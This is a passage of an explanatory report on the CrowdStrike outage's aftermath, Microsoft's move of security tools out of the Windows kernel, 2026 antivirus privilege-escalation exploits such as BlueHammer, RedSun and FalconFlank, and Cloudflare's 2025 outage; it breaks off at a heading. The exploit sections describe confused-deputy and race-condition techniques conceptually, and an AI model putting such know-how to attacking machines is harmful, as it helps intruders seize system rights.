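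A Georgia judge rejected Delta's fraud claims over statements from before June 2022, when Delta and CrowdStrike signed their agreement, but the surviving claims include those that could bring the largest damages. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability and consumer protection claims. The ruling was therefore less of a defeat for Delta than Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* suggested. According to CrowdStrike's report for the quarter to April 2026, the two sides were still exchanging evidence.

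### The other lawsuits

Shareholders sued CrowdStrike, alleging that it had misled them about its testing. They cited former employees who said the company had "no test plans and no quality assurance team". Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the case in January 2026, mainly because the shareholders had not plausibly shown an intent to defraud. They did not appeal, so the judgment is final. The judgment does not establish that the testing was adequate, because securities fraud depends on what a company told investors and what it intended. Courts also dismissed several related suits against CrowdStrike's directors and officers in March and April 2026.

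Airline passengers have had no success against CrowdStrike so far. Pitman dismissed their claims in June 2025 under the Airline Deregulation Act, which bars many state-law claims about airlines' prices, routes and services. He applied the Act even though CrowdStrike is not an airline, because the passengers were seeking compensation for delayed and cancelled flights. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026. Passengers then asked the full court to reconsider (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*), and in September one of them asked the US Supreme Court to take the case (Curley, 2026, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*).

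Delta's customers have had somewhat more success suing the airline itself. In January 2026, a federal judge let them pursue some previously dismissed claims (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*). The US government has closed its investigation of Delta's disruption, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

Homesite, which sold cyber insurance to United Airlines, has asked a federal court to rule that it owes nothing for United's losses from the outage (Romero, 2026, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*). Homesite argues that third parties have already fully compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

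CrowdStrike has offered settlements to some customers, but describes the amounts as immaterial and expects its insurance to cover them. The US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission have asked the company for information about the outage and how it records revenue. Unless Delta or another large customer wins damages well beyond the usual contract limits, the organisations whose computers crashed and their insurers will bear most of the cost.

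## Moving security tools out of the Windows kernel

After the CrowdStrike outage, some commentators argued that Microsoft should no longer let security vendors into the Windows kernel. Holland (2024), who had spent his career on kernel security software, responded in *The brass tacks of Windows kernel access* that the crash was preventable. He was right, since a bounds check would have stopped it. But Microsoft cannot ensure that every vendor includes every check, and in kernel mode one missing check can halt the machine.

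Microsoft also had its own reasons to act. More than 5,000 of its support engineers worked around the clock on the recovery, although the bug was in another company's product (Microsoft, 2024).

### What vendors gain from kernel mode

A kernel driver can start before any ordinary program. Some malware runs during startup and alters what later programs can see, so a security tool that starts after it may get false information. Windows has a type of driver for starting security tools early, called early launch anti-malware (ELAM), which can stop other drivers from loading.

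Kernel drivers can also block an action before it takes effect, using callbacks, which are functions that Windows runs whenever a certain event occurs. Watkiss explains in *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change* that Sophos's main driver still pauses operations this way. If Sophos's user-mode service only received a report afterwards, ransomware might already have encrypted a file. Sophos had five Windows drivers in 2024: one for early launch, two for files and processes, and two for network traffic.

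The third benefit is resistance to tampering. An intruder with administrator rights can stop most user-mode programs. Since Windows 8.1, vendors have been able to run their services as protected processes, which are much harder to stop. But Windows required those vendors to supply an early launch antimalware (ELAM) driver, which runs in the kernel, so a vendor that wanted this protection in 2024 could not leave the kernel entirely.

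Security vendors had already given up some kernel techniques. CrowdStrike says that before Windows Vista, almost all of them altered the kernel's own code or intercepted its internal calls, because Windows offered no supported way to get the same information. Microsoft then provided callbacks as a replacement, which made security products more stable.

### Equal access and the 2009 undertaking

In July 2024 a Microsoft spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company could not legally close off Windows the way Apple had closed off macOS. He cited a commitment Microsoft made to the European Commission in 2009, after a competition complaint, to document the Windows programming interfaces that its own security products used and to let competing products use them too.

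Critics replied that this was a promise of equal access, which did not guarantee anyone access to the kernel. If Microsoft's own security products used only user-mode interfaces, it could offer competitors the same interfaces and close the kernel to all security products. The Commission said that Microsoft was free to adapt its security design within competition law and that the company had never raised security concerns about the matter with the Commission.

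The critics' reading of the undertaking is more convincing, but in practice equal access meant kernel access as long as Microsoft's own antivirus used kernel drivers and Windows had no adequate alternative. The undertaking prevented Microsoft from simply removing its competitors from the kernel, but it does not explain why Microsoft had not built an alternative that everyone, including Microsoft, could use.

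### From the vendor summit to general availability

Microsoft met with security vendors and government officials in September 2024. According to Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024), the participants agreed that customers benefit from a choice of security products. They discussed how to release updates safely and what Windows would need to provide for vendors to do more outside the kernel. SC Media noted that Microsoft did not mention closing the kernel to vendors completely, a step that could have raised competition concerns.

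In November 2024 Microsoft promised a private preview for July 2025. The first vendors to get access included CrowdStrike, Bitdefender, ESET, SentinelOne, Trellix, Trend Micro and WithSecure, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2025). The preview was still private in November 2025. Microsoft announced general availability on 17 November 2026, almost 28 months after the outage.

In the Windows endpoint security platform, Microsoft writes and maintains the components that handle the parts of Windows where events occur, while the vendor's security product runs in user mode and determines how to respond to those events. For example, if a program tries to change a protected file, Windows can notify the product, which can then have the change blocked. The vendor no longer needs its own kernel driver for this.

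Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) lists four areas that the first release covers: file systems, processes, the registry (where Windows stores its settings) and the Object Manager, which tracks the resources that programs use. These areas match several requests that Watkiss made for Sophos after the summit. He also asked for ways to filter network traffic, block dangerous drivers and monitor calls from inside other programs. The four areas include none of these, so Sophos may still need its network drivers.

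Eight companies have announced products that will use the platform. Sophos and Bitdefender planned to start before the end of 2026, and Bitdefender planned to begin with its free antivirus program. CrowdStrike's Falcon and a preview version of Microsoft Defender are due in the first quarter of 2027, and ESET's product is due that February. SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI have promised theirs for the first half of 2027.

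Vendors that adopt the platform can keep their kernel drivers. ilSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* points out that Microsoft has not banned these drivers, and OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026) reports that Microsoft has set no deadline for all vendors to stop using them. Alex Ionescu, CrowdStrike's chief technology innovation officer, described the platform as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon already has. If Falcon's content interpreter stays in the kernel, a similar bug in it could still crash the computer after CrowdStrike adopts the platform.

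Older versions of Windows will also limit the effect. Microsoft released the platform for Windows 11, but CrowdStrike still supported Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2 when it described its design after the outage. To keep the product simple, it shipped a single kernel-level sensor for all versions of Windows. A vendor that supports such old versions must either maintain two designs or keep the old one until its last customers upgrade.

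Microsoft is also trying to reduce kernel code from other hardware and software makers. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) describes plans to replace many drivers for printers, cameras, networking and storage with standard Windows drivers or user-mode code. Graphics drivers will stay in the kernel because moving them would make them too slow. Microsoft intends to make the remaining drivers safer with compulsory compiler protections, isolation that limits how far a fault can spread, and hardware controls on access to kernel memory.

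### Rollout rules for vendors

Vendors can release updates more carefully without waiting for the new platform. New rules for the Microsoft Virus Initiative, a programme for antivirus companies that work closely with Microsoft, took effect on 1 April 2025. Members must follow them to keep the right to have their antivirus drivers signed. This gives Microsoft considerable leverage, because Windows normally won't load a kernel driver without a valid signature.

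Microsoft's *Windows security and resiliency* (2024) requires vendors to roll out all security product updates in stages and monitor the results. SecurityWeek reports that the vendors also commit to testing their incident response procedures.

The wording covers content updates as well as new program versions, so CrowdStrike's July 2024 release would have broken the rule. But the announcement does not specify how large the first group must be or how long a vendor must wait before moving to the next. A vendor could comply by sending an update to 1% of its customers, waiting five minutes and then releasing it to everyone else. That would probably catch an immediate crash, but not a fault that appears only after a restart or on an unusual system.

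As a further safeguard, Sophos can switch off a new feature for one customer, one version of the software, or everyone. This works for a fault that slows a computer down or blocks the wrong program, but not if the computer crashes before it can receive the instruction.

### Quick Machine Recovery

Microsoft announced Quick Machine Recovery, a feature for repairing computers that cannot start, in November 2024 and released it in August 2025. When a computer repeatedly fails to start, it can instead start the Windows Recovery Environment, a small separate system for repairs. If the same fault has affected many computers, Microsoft can send a fix to that environment through Windows Update.

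If Quick Machine Recovery had existed in July 2024, Microsoft could probably have used it to delete CrowdStrike's faulty file remotely once engineers had identified it. Computers would still have crashed before then, and each would have needed a network connection in the recovery environment. As of November 2025, that environment could use Windows' wired network settings, but support for secured company Wi-Fi was still to come.

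The feature gives Microsoft another privileged way to change customers' computers, and a faulty repair could affect many at once. Microsoft has therefore been adding a way for organisations to manage and approve these repairs, as they do ordinary updates. It has also been developing tools for faults on single machines, including one that returns a computer to an earlier state and one that lets administrators run repair scripts remotely.

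### Apple's Endpoint Security framework

Apple moved security tools out of its kernel sooner and more abruptly. It introduced its Endpoint Security framework in 2019 and made such interfaces the normal route for security products about a year later, in macOS Big Sur. Through the framework, a product in user mode can receive notifications of events, or requests to approve certain operations before they happen. Each request has a deadline, and macOS terminates a product that misses it. This avoids the kind of freeze that Ormandy caused with Sophos's older Mac scanner, but the Mac loses the product's protection until the product restarts.

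Sophos found the change difficult. According to Watkiss, the new interfaces could not at first replace kernel extensions in products that customers used, so vendors could not test them under real conditions. Many essential functions arrived late in the test period, and Apple gave vendors no detailed plan or notice of the release date. Microsoft's long private preview avoided some of these problems but made customers wait longer.

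Mac owners can still allow kernel extensions, but only by turning off several macOS security features. Watkiss thinks this inconvenience persuaded customers and vendors to move away from them, and that a single switch might not have. Microsoft has not created a comparable obstacle, so vendors have less reason to finish the move.

CrowdStrike has used Apple's framework in its Mac product, which shows that a vendor can sell a serious endpoint security tool without a kernel driver. Macs escaped the July 2024 outage because CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file only to Windows machines, so their escape does not show that the framework works.

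### Linux and the eBPF verifier

Linux offers a different compromise, called eBPF, which lets a security tool run small programs inside the kernel. Before a program runs, the kernel's verifier checks the paths the program could take. The verifier rejects the program unless it can establish that the program will finish and use only permitted memory.

When an eBPF program reads an entry from a list of 20, the verifier works out the range of possible entry numbers. If the number could be 21, the verifier rejects the program, and the programmer has to add a check. CrowdStrike's interpreter had no such check, so a verifier of this kind should have rejected its faulty lookup.

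The verifier's strictness also limits what the programs can do. Watkiss wrote in 2024 that Linux's eBPF programs could not match text against patterns as the interpreter did, because the verifier limits their complexity. Sophos therefore uses eBPF to collect events and do some simple filtering, then analyses the events in user mode. Microsoft has an experimental version of eBPF for Windows, which Watkiss thought could help collect events but would be hard to use for blocking them.

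For file scanning on Linux, Sophos replaced its kernel driver with fanotify, a standard interface that reports file operations to a program in user mode. Its current products collect these reports and scan files in the background. This is less likely to delay other programs, but a program may be able to use a malicious file before the scan finishes.

The verifier can also be wrong. In March 2020 the security researcher Manfred Paul exploited a flaw in it, CVE-2020-8835, at the hacking contest Pwn2Own. The verifier miscalculated the range of some values after 32-bit operations. If it calculates that the number of a list entry must be 0 when it can be 1,000, it approves a program that reads or writes far outside the list. Paul used the flaw to gain full rights on an Ubuntu computer from an ordinary account. Many Linux distributions now let only privileged users load eBPF programs, which makes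 such flaws harder to reach. Security tools run with those privileges, so they still load eBPF programs.

Security sensors have crashed Linux as well. In June 2024, a month before the Windows outage, Red Hat warned that some machines with one version of its Linux kernel crashed after startup when CrowdStrike's sensor was running. Because the warning concerned only that version, a kernel bug may have contributed. Even a security product without its own driver depends on the kernel code behind the interfaces it uses.

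### Objections to the move

CrowdStrike argues that some tasks on Windows are too fast or too close to the kernel for a user-mode program to handle. Ransomware, for example, can change a file's contents in memory and leave Windows to write the changes to disk. These writes appear only as paging, which moves data between memory and disk. If Windows held one of these writes until a user-mode tool approved it, the tool might need a page of its own memory that was still on disk, and Windows and the tool could wait for each other indefinitely.

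This argument is sound against sending every event to user mode but weaker as a case for vendors' own drivers, because Windows could handle the most time-critical events itself, using rules supplied by vendors. Microsoft has at least partly taken this approach, since the new platform includes filtering and enforcement as well as notifications. As ilSoftware.it notes, vendors have yet to show how quickly they can move their existing features while keeping comparable protection and speed.

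Tampering is harder to address. Watkiss points out that a kernel driver can terminate any process, including a protected security process, and that attackers commonly use drivers this way. If vendors leave the kernel but attackers can still get in, the vendors are at a disadvantage. Microsoft is raising the standard for signing drivers and already blocks a list of vulnerable ones. Both measures help, but an attacker needs only one signed driver with a suitable flaw that is not yet on the list. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Talks Kernel Drivers Post CrowdStrike Outage* (2024) quotes David Weston, the Microsoft vice president responsible for Windows security, as saying in July 2024 that vendors must balance visibility and tamper resistance against the risk of running in the kernel.

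Vendors also worry about depending on Microsoft because it is a competitor. It sells Defender to the same organisations that buy CrowdStrike's and Sophos's products, and it now decides which events those products can observe without a driver. A rival that invents a new detection method may have to ask Microsoft for the necessary interface and wait for it. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, warned in 2024 that the world would not be more secure if only Microsoft could provide effective endpoint security. ESET insisted that kernel access had to remain an option.

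Microsoft responds that vendors helped design the platform. CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* reports that dozens of them contributed, and quotes a promise that the process would be "equal and transparent". Defender is also due to use the platform, no earlier than some of its competitors. This is encouraging, but the fairest test will be whether Microsoft removes Defender's kernel drivers before it asks other vendors to remove theirs. Until then, leaving kernel access open is the simplest way to protect competition, although it also leaves customers exposed to faulty drivers.

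### Which failures would become less serious

If CrowdStrike's interpreter had run in user mode in July 2024, the bad memory read would normally have ended only the sensor's process. Windows could have restarted the sensor, which might have read the same file and crashed again. The computer would have kept running without some or all of its protection, and CrowdStrike could have sent a corrected file over the network. For most organisations, a few hours without one security tool would have been much better than losing the use of their computers.

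The platform cannot prevent a mistake like McAfee's in 2010, because a user-mode product can still block or remove the wrong file. A product can also slow the whole machine if Windows has to wait for its decisions. Microsoft has added ways to recover when a product or protection rule causes trouble during startup. These should help with the worst of these faults, but a bad rule can also take effect hours later.

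Moving to user mode gives less protection against hijacking, because a user-mode service may still run as SYSTEM. Defender's clean-up flaws of 2026 were in code that already ran in user mode. CrowdStrike also argued, in defence of its driver, that user mode does not make a product safe without careful design. The company's malware analysis engine has done some of its work in a restricted sandbox since 2017, which protects against hijacking better than a move to user mode alone.

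The platform may also make some rare failures more widespread. Today a bug in Sophos's driver affects Sophos's customers, while a bug in Microsoft's shared component could affect customers of every vendor that relies on it. Watkiss called this a monoculture risk. Such failures should be less frequent, because Microsoft can test one shared component more thoroughly than dozens of private drivers. Microsoft would need to release changes in stages, because a customer could no longer avoid a fault in the component by choosing a different security vendor.

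## Antivirus clean-up functions turned against the machine in 2026

Moving a security tool into user mode does not help much if an ordinary user can manipulate it into misusing its privileges. From April 2026, a researcher calling himself Nightmare Eclipse published a series of flaws in Microsoft Defender (formerly Windows Defender), most of which allowed this. In August and September he also published flaws in products from Kaspersky, Avast and CrowdStrike. He usually released working exploit code before the vendor had a fix, and attackers used at least three of the exploits. *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity* (Kovacs, 2026) identifies him as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former employee of Microsoft Germany.

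To exploit these flaws, an attacker must already be able to run a program on the computer, perhaps because a user opened a malicious attachment. An ordinary account cannot switch off the machine's defences or read other users' files, so intruders who control one often look for a way to gain SYSTEM's rights.

### The confused deputy

Suppose the caretaker of an office building has keys to every room. The tenant of room 12, who has no key to room 14, asks him to throw out a broken chair. The caretaker sees the chair in room 12 and goes to fetch a trolley. While he is away, the tenant swaps the number plates of the two rooms. The caretaker comes back, unlocks the door now marked 12 and throws out someone else's chair.

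Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it has rights that its user lacks and the user manipulates it into using those rights on the wrong target.

A file's path is the list of folders that leads to it. Windows looks up the path each time a program uses it, and a link in one of the folders can redirect it somewhere else. If an antivirus scanner examines a file and then uses the path again to delete it, the path may by then lead to a different file. Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. It is a kind of race condition, an error that depends on the order in which two programs act.

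Antivirus clean-up is especially prone to such errors because it works on files in folders that ordinary users control, but needs permission to change files anywhere on the machine. An attacker can also trigger it at will by planting a file that the scanner recognises as malicious. The scanner may then disable another program by deleting the wrong file, or write to the wrong place and replace a program that Windows runs with full rights.

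A scanner can open a file once and keep it open, so that it checks and changes the same file even if the path later points to a different one. It can also refuse to follow links, or do the work with the user's rights instead of its own. But an antivirus product handles files in many places, and its programmers have to handle them safely in every one.

A memory-safe language would not prevent these errors, because the program never reads or writes outside its own memory. Defender's sandbox offers little help either, because disinfection runs outside it.

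### BlueHammer and RedSun

Naceri published the BlueHammer exploit on 3 April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Researcher drops two more Microsoft Defender zero-days*. Will Dormann, an analyst at the security company Tharros, confirmed that it worked. He said it combined a time-of-check to time-of-use error with confusion over a file's path, according to *Восемь 0-day против Microsoft* (2026) in the Russian security magazine Хакер. An ordinary user could exploit Defender's file handling to reach the database where Windows keeps the password hashes of local accounts, and from there gain SYSTEM rights.

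Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-33825, on 14 April. Four days earlier, the security company Huntress had seen Defender block an attempt to use BlueHammer on a real machine, so Microsoft could detect at least the published version before it had a fix.

RedSun, which Naceri published on 16 April, exploited a Defender function that restores files. Antivirus products need such functions because they sometimes remove harmless files. According to Naceri, when Defender found a malicious file with what he called a cloud tag, it wrote the file back to its original location. An attacker could redirect that write to make Defender overwrite a system file. "I think antimalware products are supposed to remove malicious files," he wrote in a post quoted in HotHardware's *Rejected By Microsoft, 3 Defender Zero-Days Are Now Actively Exploited*.

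ToolsLib reports that the US vulnerability database classifies RedSun (CVE-2026-41091) as link following, which fits his description. In this type of flaw, a privileged program follows a link in the file system without properly checking where it leads.

Huntress saw an attacker use RedSun on the day Naceri published it. The attacker had renamed the exploit files to look harmless and put them in a user's Pictures and Downloads folders. Before running them, the attacker typed commands to find out what rights the account had, which passwords the machine had stored and how the organisation's network accounts were arranged. The attacker was evidently working through the network by hand, and Huntress isolated the organisation to contain the intrusion.

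Microsoft had a fix for RedSun by late May. The flaw affected versions of Defender's engine up to 1.1.26030.3008, according to the security consultancy Tech Jack Solutions (2026), and CISA gave federal civilian agencies until 3 June to deal with it.

### UnDefend and the rights it needs

Naceri published UnDefend on the same day as RedSun. UnDefend stops Defender from receiving new detection data, and Help Net Security reports that it can disable Defender entirely when Microsoft releases a major update to it. It does not give an attacker more rights. Microsoft classifies the flaw, CVE-2026-45498, as uncontrolled resource consumption, so it is not a confused deputy in the strict sense.

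Press reports disagree about who can exploit the flaw. Help Net Security and HotHardware state that an ordinary user can, while Computer Weekly's *Microsoft hits out over irresponsible vulnerability disclosure* describes an attacker with elevated access. Microsoft's severity rating supports the first two. It uses CVSS, a standard 0-to-10 scale that takes into account the privileges an attacker needs. AKAOMA's *CVE-2026-45498 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026) reproduces the rating, which lists the attack as requiring local access to the machine but no privileges.

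The overall score is a check on that copy. The public record that Microsoft supplied, MITRE's *Microsoft Defender Denial of Service Vulnerability*, gives a score of 4.0. With the other entries unchanged, the CVSS formula gives 4.0 if the attacker needs no privileges, 3.3 if they need an ordinary user's rights, and 2.3 if they need an administrator's. Microsoft therefore did not consider elevated access necessary.

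A score of 4.0 counts as moderate, which probably understates the flaw's value to an intruder. CVSS rates the direct harm, and UnDefend on its own only degrades one program. But an intruder can use it to keep Defender from getting the updates it needs to recognise later malware. Microsoft also delivers fixes for Defender through Defender's own updates, so blocking them might keep a flaw like RedSun open on that machine.

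Microsoft (2026) published its advisory on 19 May, 33 days after the exploit appeared, and marked the flaw as exploited. Defender platform versions 4.18.26040.7 and later contain the fix. CISA added UnDefend to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 20 May, as Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-45498* (2026) records.

In September Naceri published another exploit with a similar effect, BigDiskBuster, which makes updates fail by using up free disk space. Defender keeps running with old detection data, according to Хакер's *Nightmare Eclipse раскрыл свою личность и опубликовал новый 0-day-эксплоит* (2026). Naceri said the exploit worked on all supported versions of Windows but still had bugs.

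### RoguePlanet and two incomplete fixes

By 10 June Naceri had published RoguePlanet, a race condition in Defender that gave an attacker SYSTEM rights. *The researcher Microsoft threatened just dropped a seventh Windows zero-day* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it appeared hours after Microsoft released its monthly updates, with a record 200 fixes. Customers might therefore have to wait a month for the next regular updates. A week later Microsoft was still preparing a patch, according to *Microsoft says it's hard at work on a patch* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

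Microsoft fixed RoguePlanet, CVE-2026-50656, in early July through an update to Defender's engine. Naceri claimed that the extra protections in this update could make Defender quarantine files so large that they filled the system disk. TechSpot's *Microsoft's patch for a Windows Defender 0-day* explains that the attack needed a specially prepared file server. Microsoft had not commented at the time.

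In August he published ShieldBreak, which bypassed the RoguePlanet fix. Harper reports in *Microsoft Scrambles To Patch ShieldBreak Zero-Day Flaw In Windows Defender* that RoguePlanet had worked only some of the time. Naceri claimed that ShieldBreak worked every time. Dormann confirmed that it worked if Defender was switched on. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-69414, in engine version 1.1.26080.3, shortly before the September updates.

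Naceri then published ShieldCrash, which he said triggered the same underlying error through a place that Microsoft had missed. It could use SYSTEM's rights to read any file on fully updated versions of Windows. Arghire's *New 'ShieldCrash' Zero-Day Exploit Targets Microsoft Defender* (2026) describes it as giving full SYSTEM privileges, but Хакер's *Появился новый 0-day-эксплоит ShieldCrash для повышения привилегий через Microsoft Defender* (2026) reports that Naceri said the published version could not write files or open a command line with SYSTEM's rights, though he might extend it later. Read access can still be serious, since the files on a machine include stored password data.

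On 8 September CrowdStrike was still checking the claim and knew of no patch from Microsoft, according to ITmedia's *Windows Defenderの脆弱性 修正からわずか数日で修正回避のPoC登場*. In November Punto Informatico's *SignDrop* reported that Microsoft had patched nearly all of Naceri's flaws, but it did not list the exceptions, so it is unclear whether ShieldCrash was patched. Press reports on RoguePlanet, ShieldBreak and ShieldCrash describe tests by researchers rather than attacks.

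Two bypasses in about two months suggest that Microsoft blocked particular ways of triggering the error without changing the design that allowed it. A confused deputy flaw can arise wherever a privileged program acts on a file path that someone else controls, so the vendor has to find every such place or change how the program refers to files. A missing bounds check is usually easier to fix because the faulty copy happens at one place in the code.

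The November exploit, SignDrop, combined Defender with a Windows component that other programs use to keep logs. Microsoft had strengthened this component in October 2025 to stop attackers tampering with log files. The new protection creates an extra file beside each log. Clubic's *Cette nouvelle faille zero-day détourne un dispositif de sécurité de Windows 11* explains that if an ordinary user made the log and a privileged program opens it, Windows creates the extra file with the program's rights but lets the user change it. Defender can be that privileged program. *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit 'SignDrop'* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the exploit makes Windows create files on behalf of the antivirus process and that, according to Naceri, this could also defeat Defender's protection against tampering.

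Naceri estimated that 80% of Windows installations were vulnerable. Dormann reproduced the attack on only one of his many test machines, so the true share may be much lower. Microsoft had not yet released a patch, but said that it was investigating, that Defender blocked attempts to use the exploit and that it had seen no attacks.

### CrowdStrike, Kaspersky and Avast

CrowdStrike's Falcon can remove suspicious macros, small programs inside Office documents, before a user opens the file. To do this, it has to change the user's file with Falcon's own rights. On 3 September 2026 Naceri published FalconFlank, which exploited this feature. The security company Arctic Wolf describes the fault as a gap between checking and use that lets an attacker run code as SYSTEM. Security Arsenal classes it as a confused deputy.

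The exploit worked on current versions of Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025, but only where the customer had chosen a particular level of protection and switched on macro removal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researcher Shares CrowdStrike Privilege Escalation Zero Day* reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont confirmed it worked. CrowdStrike said it was investigating and told customers to turn off macro removal in the meantime. It added detection of the attack's behaviour on 4 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *CrowdStrike Investigates FalconFlank Zero-Day as PoC Reaches SYSTEM* (2026). The flaw had no CVE number as of 7 September, and CrowdStrike was still examining the report on 10 September. Detection helps against the published exploit, but Naceri had expected detection and noted that testers could disguise the code.

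In 2025, CrowdStrike had fixed two related flaws that let an attacker who could already run code on a machine delete files on it. One was a race condition, which CrowdStrike rated 5.6 out of 10 for severity. Researchers reported both flaws through the company's bug bounty programme, so it could publish the fixed versions and the details together.

Naceri had published HardBreacher, an exploit for Kaspersky Endpoint Security, in late August. It raised an attacker's privileges in version 14.0.0.504 of the Windows product, according to Techzine. Kaspersky said it had fixed the flaw and customers would receive the update automatically or by updating the product's databases manually.

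His exploit for Avast, PrettyPrague, misused the product's sandbox to extract the Windows password database and gain SYSTEM privileges. Gen Digital, which owns Avast, confirmed that the flaw affected some of its products and said it was working on fixes, according to Хакер's *Nightmare Eclipse обнародовал эксплоит для уязвимости в CrowdStrike Falcon* (2026). By 10 September, the magazine listed the Avast and Kaspersky flaws as fixed.

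Beaumont thought it natural for Naceri to move on from Microsoft, because the whole endpoint security market had such problems. Naceri alone got results in three more products within a couple of weeks, which supports Beaumont's view.

### The dispute over disclosure

Researchers who find a flaw usually report it privately and give the vendor time to fix it before publishing. Microsoft calls this coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Naceri said he had tried it and the Microsoft Security Response Center, which receives such reports, had ignored him. He also accused the centre of withholding rewards, closing his reporting account, getting his exploit collections removed from the code-sharing sites GitHub and GitLab, and threatening to ruin his life.

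Outsiders can verify little of this. Microsoft credited BlueHammer to two other people, Zen Dodd and Yuanpei Xu, but Naceri could still have reported it, as he claims, since several researchers can find the same flaw. HotHardware reports a suggestion that Microsoft may have rejected his report because it lacked a video of the exploit. Dormann and other researchers had already complained about that requirement.

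Naceri also had a personal grievance. By his own account, he had worked in the response centre until Microsoft dismissed him in 2025, a few months before he would have qualified for permanent residence in Germany. He challenged the dismissal in a Cologne labour court and lost. He has admitted lying when he said Microsoft had sued him. This weakens the accusations that rest only on his word, but not the technical findings, because other researchers reproduced several of his exploits.

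Microsoft said in May that publishing exploit code for unpatched flaws was "never justifiable" and had put customers at unnecessary risk. It also warned of legal action, which many security researchers took as a threat against Naceri. After they protested, Microsoft said it had "no intention to pursue action against individuals conducting or publishing their security research", as quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft's nemesis returns*. The company made this concession on social media, and its original blog post was still online in August, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft threatened legal action*. Punto Informatico reported in November that Microsoft had taken no legal action.

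The attacks in April support Microsoft's main objection. An intruder used RedSun and UnDefend on the day Naceri released them, so his code reached attackers weeks before customers had a fix. His defenders hold the company responsible for the flaws. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Computer Weekly that a vendor as rich as Microsoft could not expect researchers to subsidise its security, and that these flaws should never have shipped. He also thought the customary 90 days of secrecy had become too long, because AI had made vulnerabilities much quicker to find. Both criticisms may be fair, but neither required Naceri to publish working code without warning, since he could have announced that a flaw existed and held back the exploit.

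### Switching off part of the protection

Until a fix arrived, the main advice to customers was to turn off some of their protection. For RedSun, HotHardware suggested disabling Defender or its cloud-delivered protection. For ShieldBreak, Malwarebytes, which sells a competing product, pointed out that customers could disable Defender and use another product. Malwarebytes had an interest in this advice, but Dormann's test supports the technical point.

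Disabling Defender without a replacement would have made most people less safe. The exploit helps only an attacker who can already run code on the machine, and Defender may stop malware from running there in the first place. Replacing Defender also carries some risk, since Naceri found flaws in rival products within weeks.

CrowdStrike's customers gave up less protection by following its advice, because they could turn off macro removal and still rely on a cloud service to check Office files for malware. A vendor can offer a narrow measure like this only if customers can turn off each clean-up function separately. SignDrop left customers with no comparable choice, because turning off the log protection would stop the exploit but again expose Windows to the attacks that the protection was meant to prevent.

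## Cloudflare's outages of November and December 2025

On 18 November 2025, many website owners could not switch off a faulty security function because it belonged to the internet company Cloudflare, and the same fault stopped them from logging in to Cloudflare's control panel. The owner of a computer can usually switch off a faulty security function on it.

When someone opens a page on a Cloudflare customer's website, the request goes first to Cloudflare's servers. Cloudflare decrypts it, and a program called the core proxy applies the security checks the customer has chosen. If the request passes, Cloudflare answers it from a stored copy of the page or fetches the page from the customer's own server. This setup keeps a lot of hostile traffic away from the customer's server, but if the core proxy fails, visitors get an error page even though the site itself is working. Cloudflare estimates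 that about 20% of websites use its services, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025).

### Bot scores and the feature file

Many requests to websites come from bots, programs that visit sites automatically. Some bots index pages for search engines, while others try stolen passwords. Cloudflare's Bot Management uses a machine-learned classifier to score each request, and a low score means the request probably came from a bot. Customers can write rules that block requests with low scores.

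The classifier judges a request by a set of traits called features, which Cloudflare lists in a feature file. In its report on the November outage, Cloudflare (2025) says it rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network so that the classifier could keep up with new bots. As CrowdStrike did with its channel files, Cloudflare sent out the feature file without the staged rollout it used for new software.

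### A file with more than 200 features

To build the feature file, a program ran a query that listed the columns of a table, and each column became a feature. The query specified the table's name but not its database. This had never mattered, because the program's account could list the columns in only one database. A second database held the underlying tables, which had the same columns.

At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, Cloudflare changed the permissions so that accounts could also see the second database. The change was meant to help make queries more secure and reliable by running them under individual accounts instead of a shared one. But the query now returned columns from both databases, which filled the feature file with duplicates.

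The core proxy had set aside memory for 200 features, and Cloudflare was using only about 60. Cloudflare reported that the file doubled in size, which would make about 120 features, but also that the faulty file had more than 200, without giving an exact count. Perhaps the file already listed more features than the classifier used, or the duplicates more than tripled the number of features.

The new version of the proxy checked the file against the limit and correctly rejected it. CrowdStrike's interpreter had lacked a similar check in July 2024. But Cloudflare's programmers had not specified what the proxy should do after rejecting the file. The code, written in Rust, used a function called unwrap, which returns an operation's result if it succeeds and halts the code if it fails. Programmers use unwrap when they are sure the operation will succeed, and this file came from Cloudflare's own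 systems. When the proxy rejected the file, it stopped processing the request and returned an error to the visitor.

### A score of zero for everyone

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the core proxy, FL, to a new one, FL2. On FL2, any traffic that depended on the bot module produced errors. FL kept running, but it could not calculate bot scores and gave every request a score of zero.

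The effect of that zero depended on each customer's rules. Shops that blocked likely bots also turned away human customers, while shops that did not use the scores noticed nothing. FL avoided a crash but replaced a missing score with the score of an obvious bot. If it had marked the score as missing, customers could have written a rule for that case. Continuing to use the previous feature file would have been better still, since it was only minutes old and would have given nearly the usual accuracy.

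### Three hours of errors

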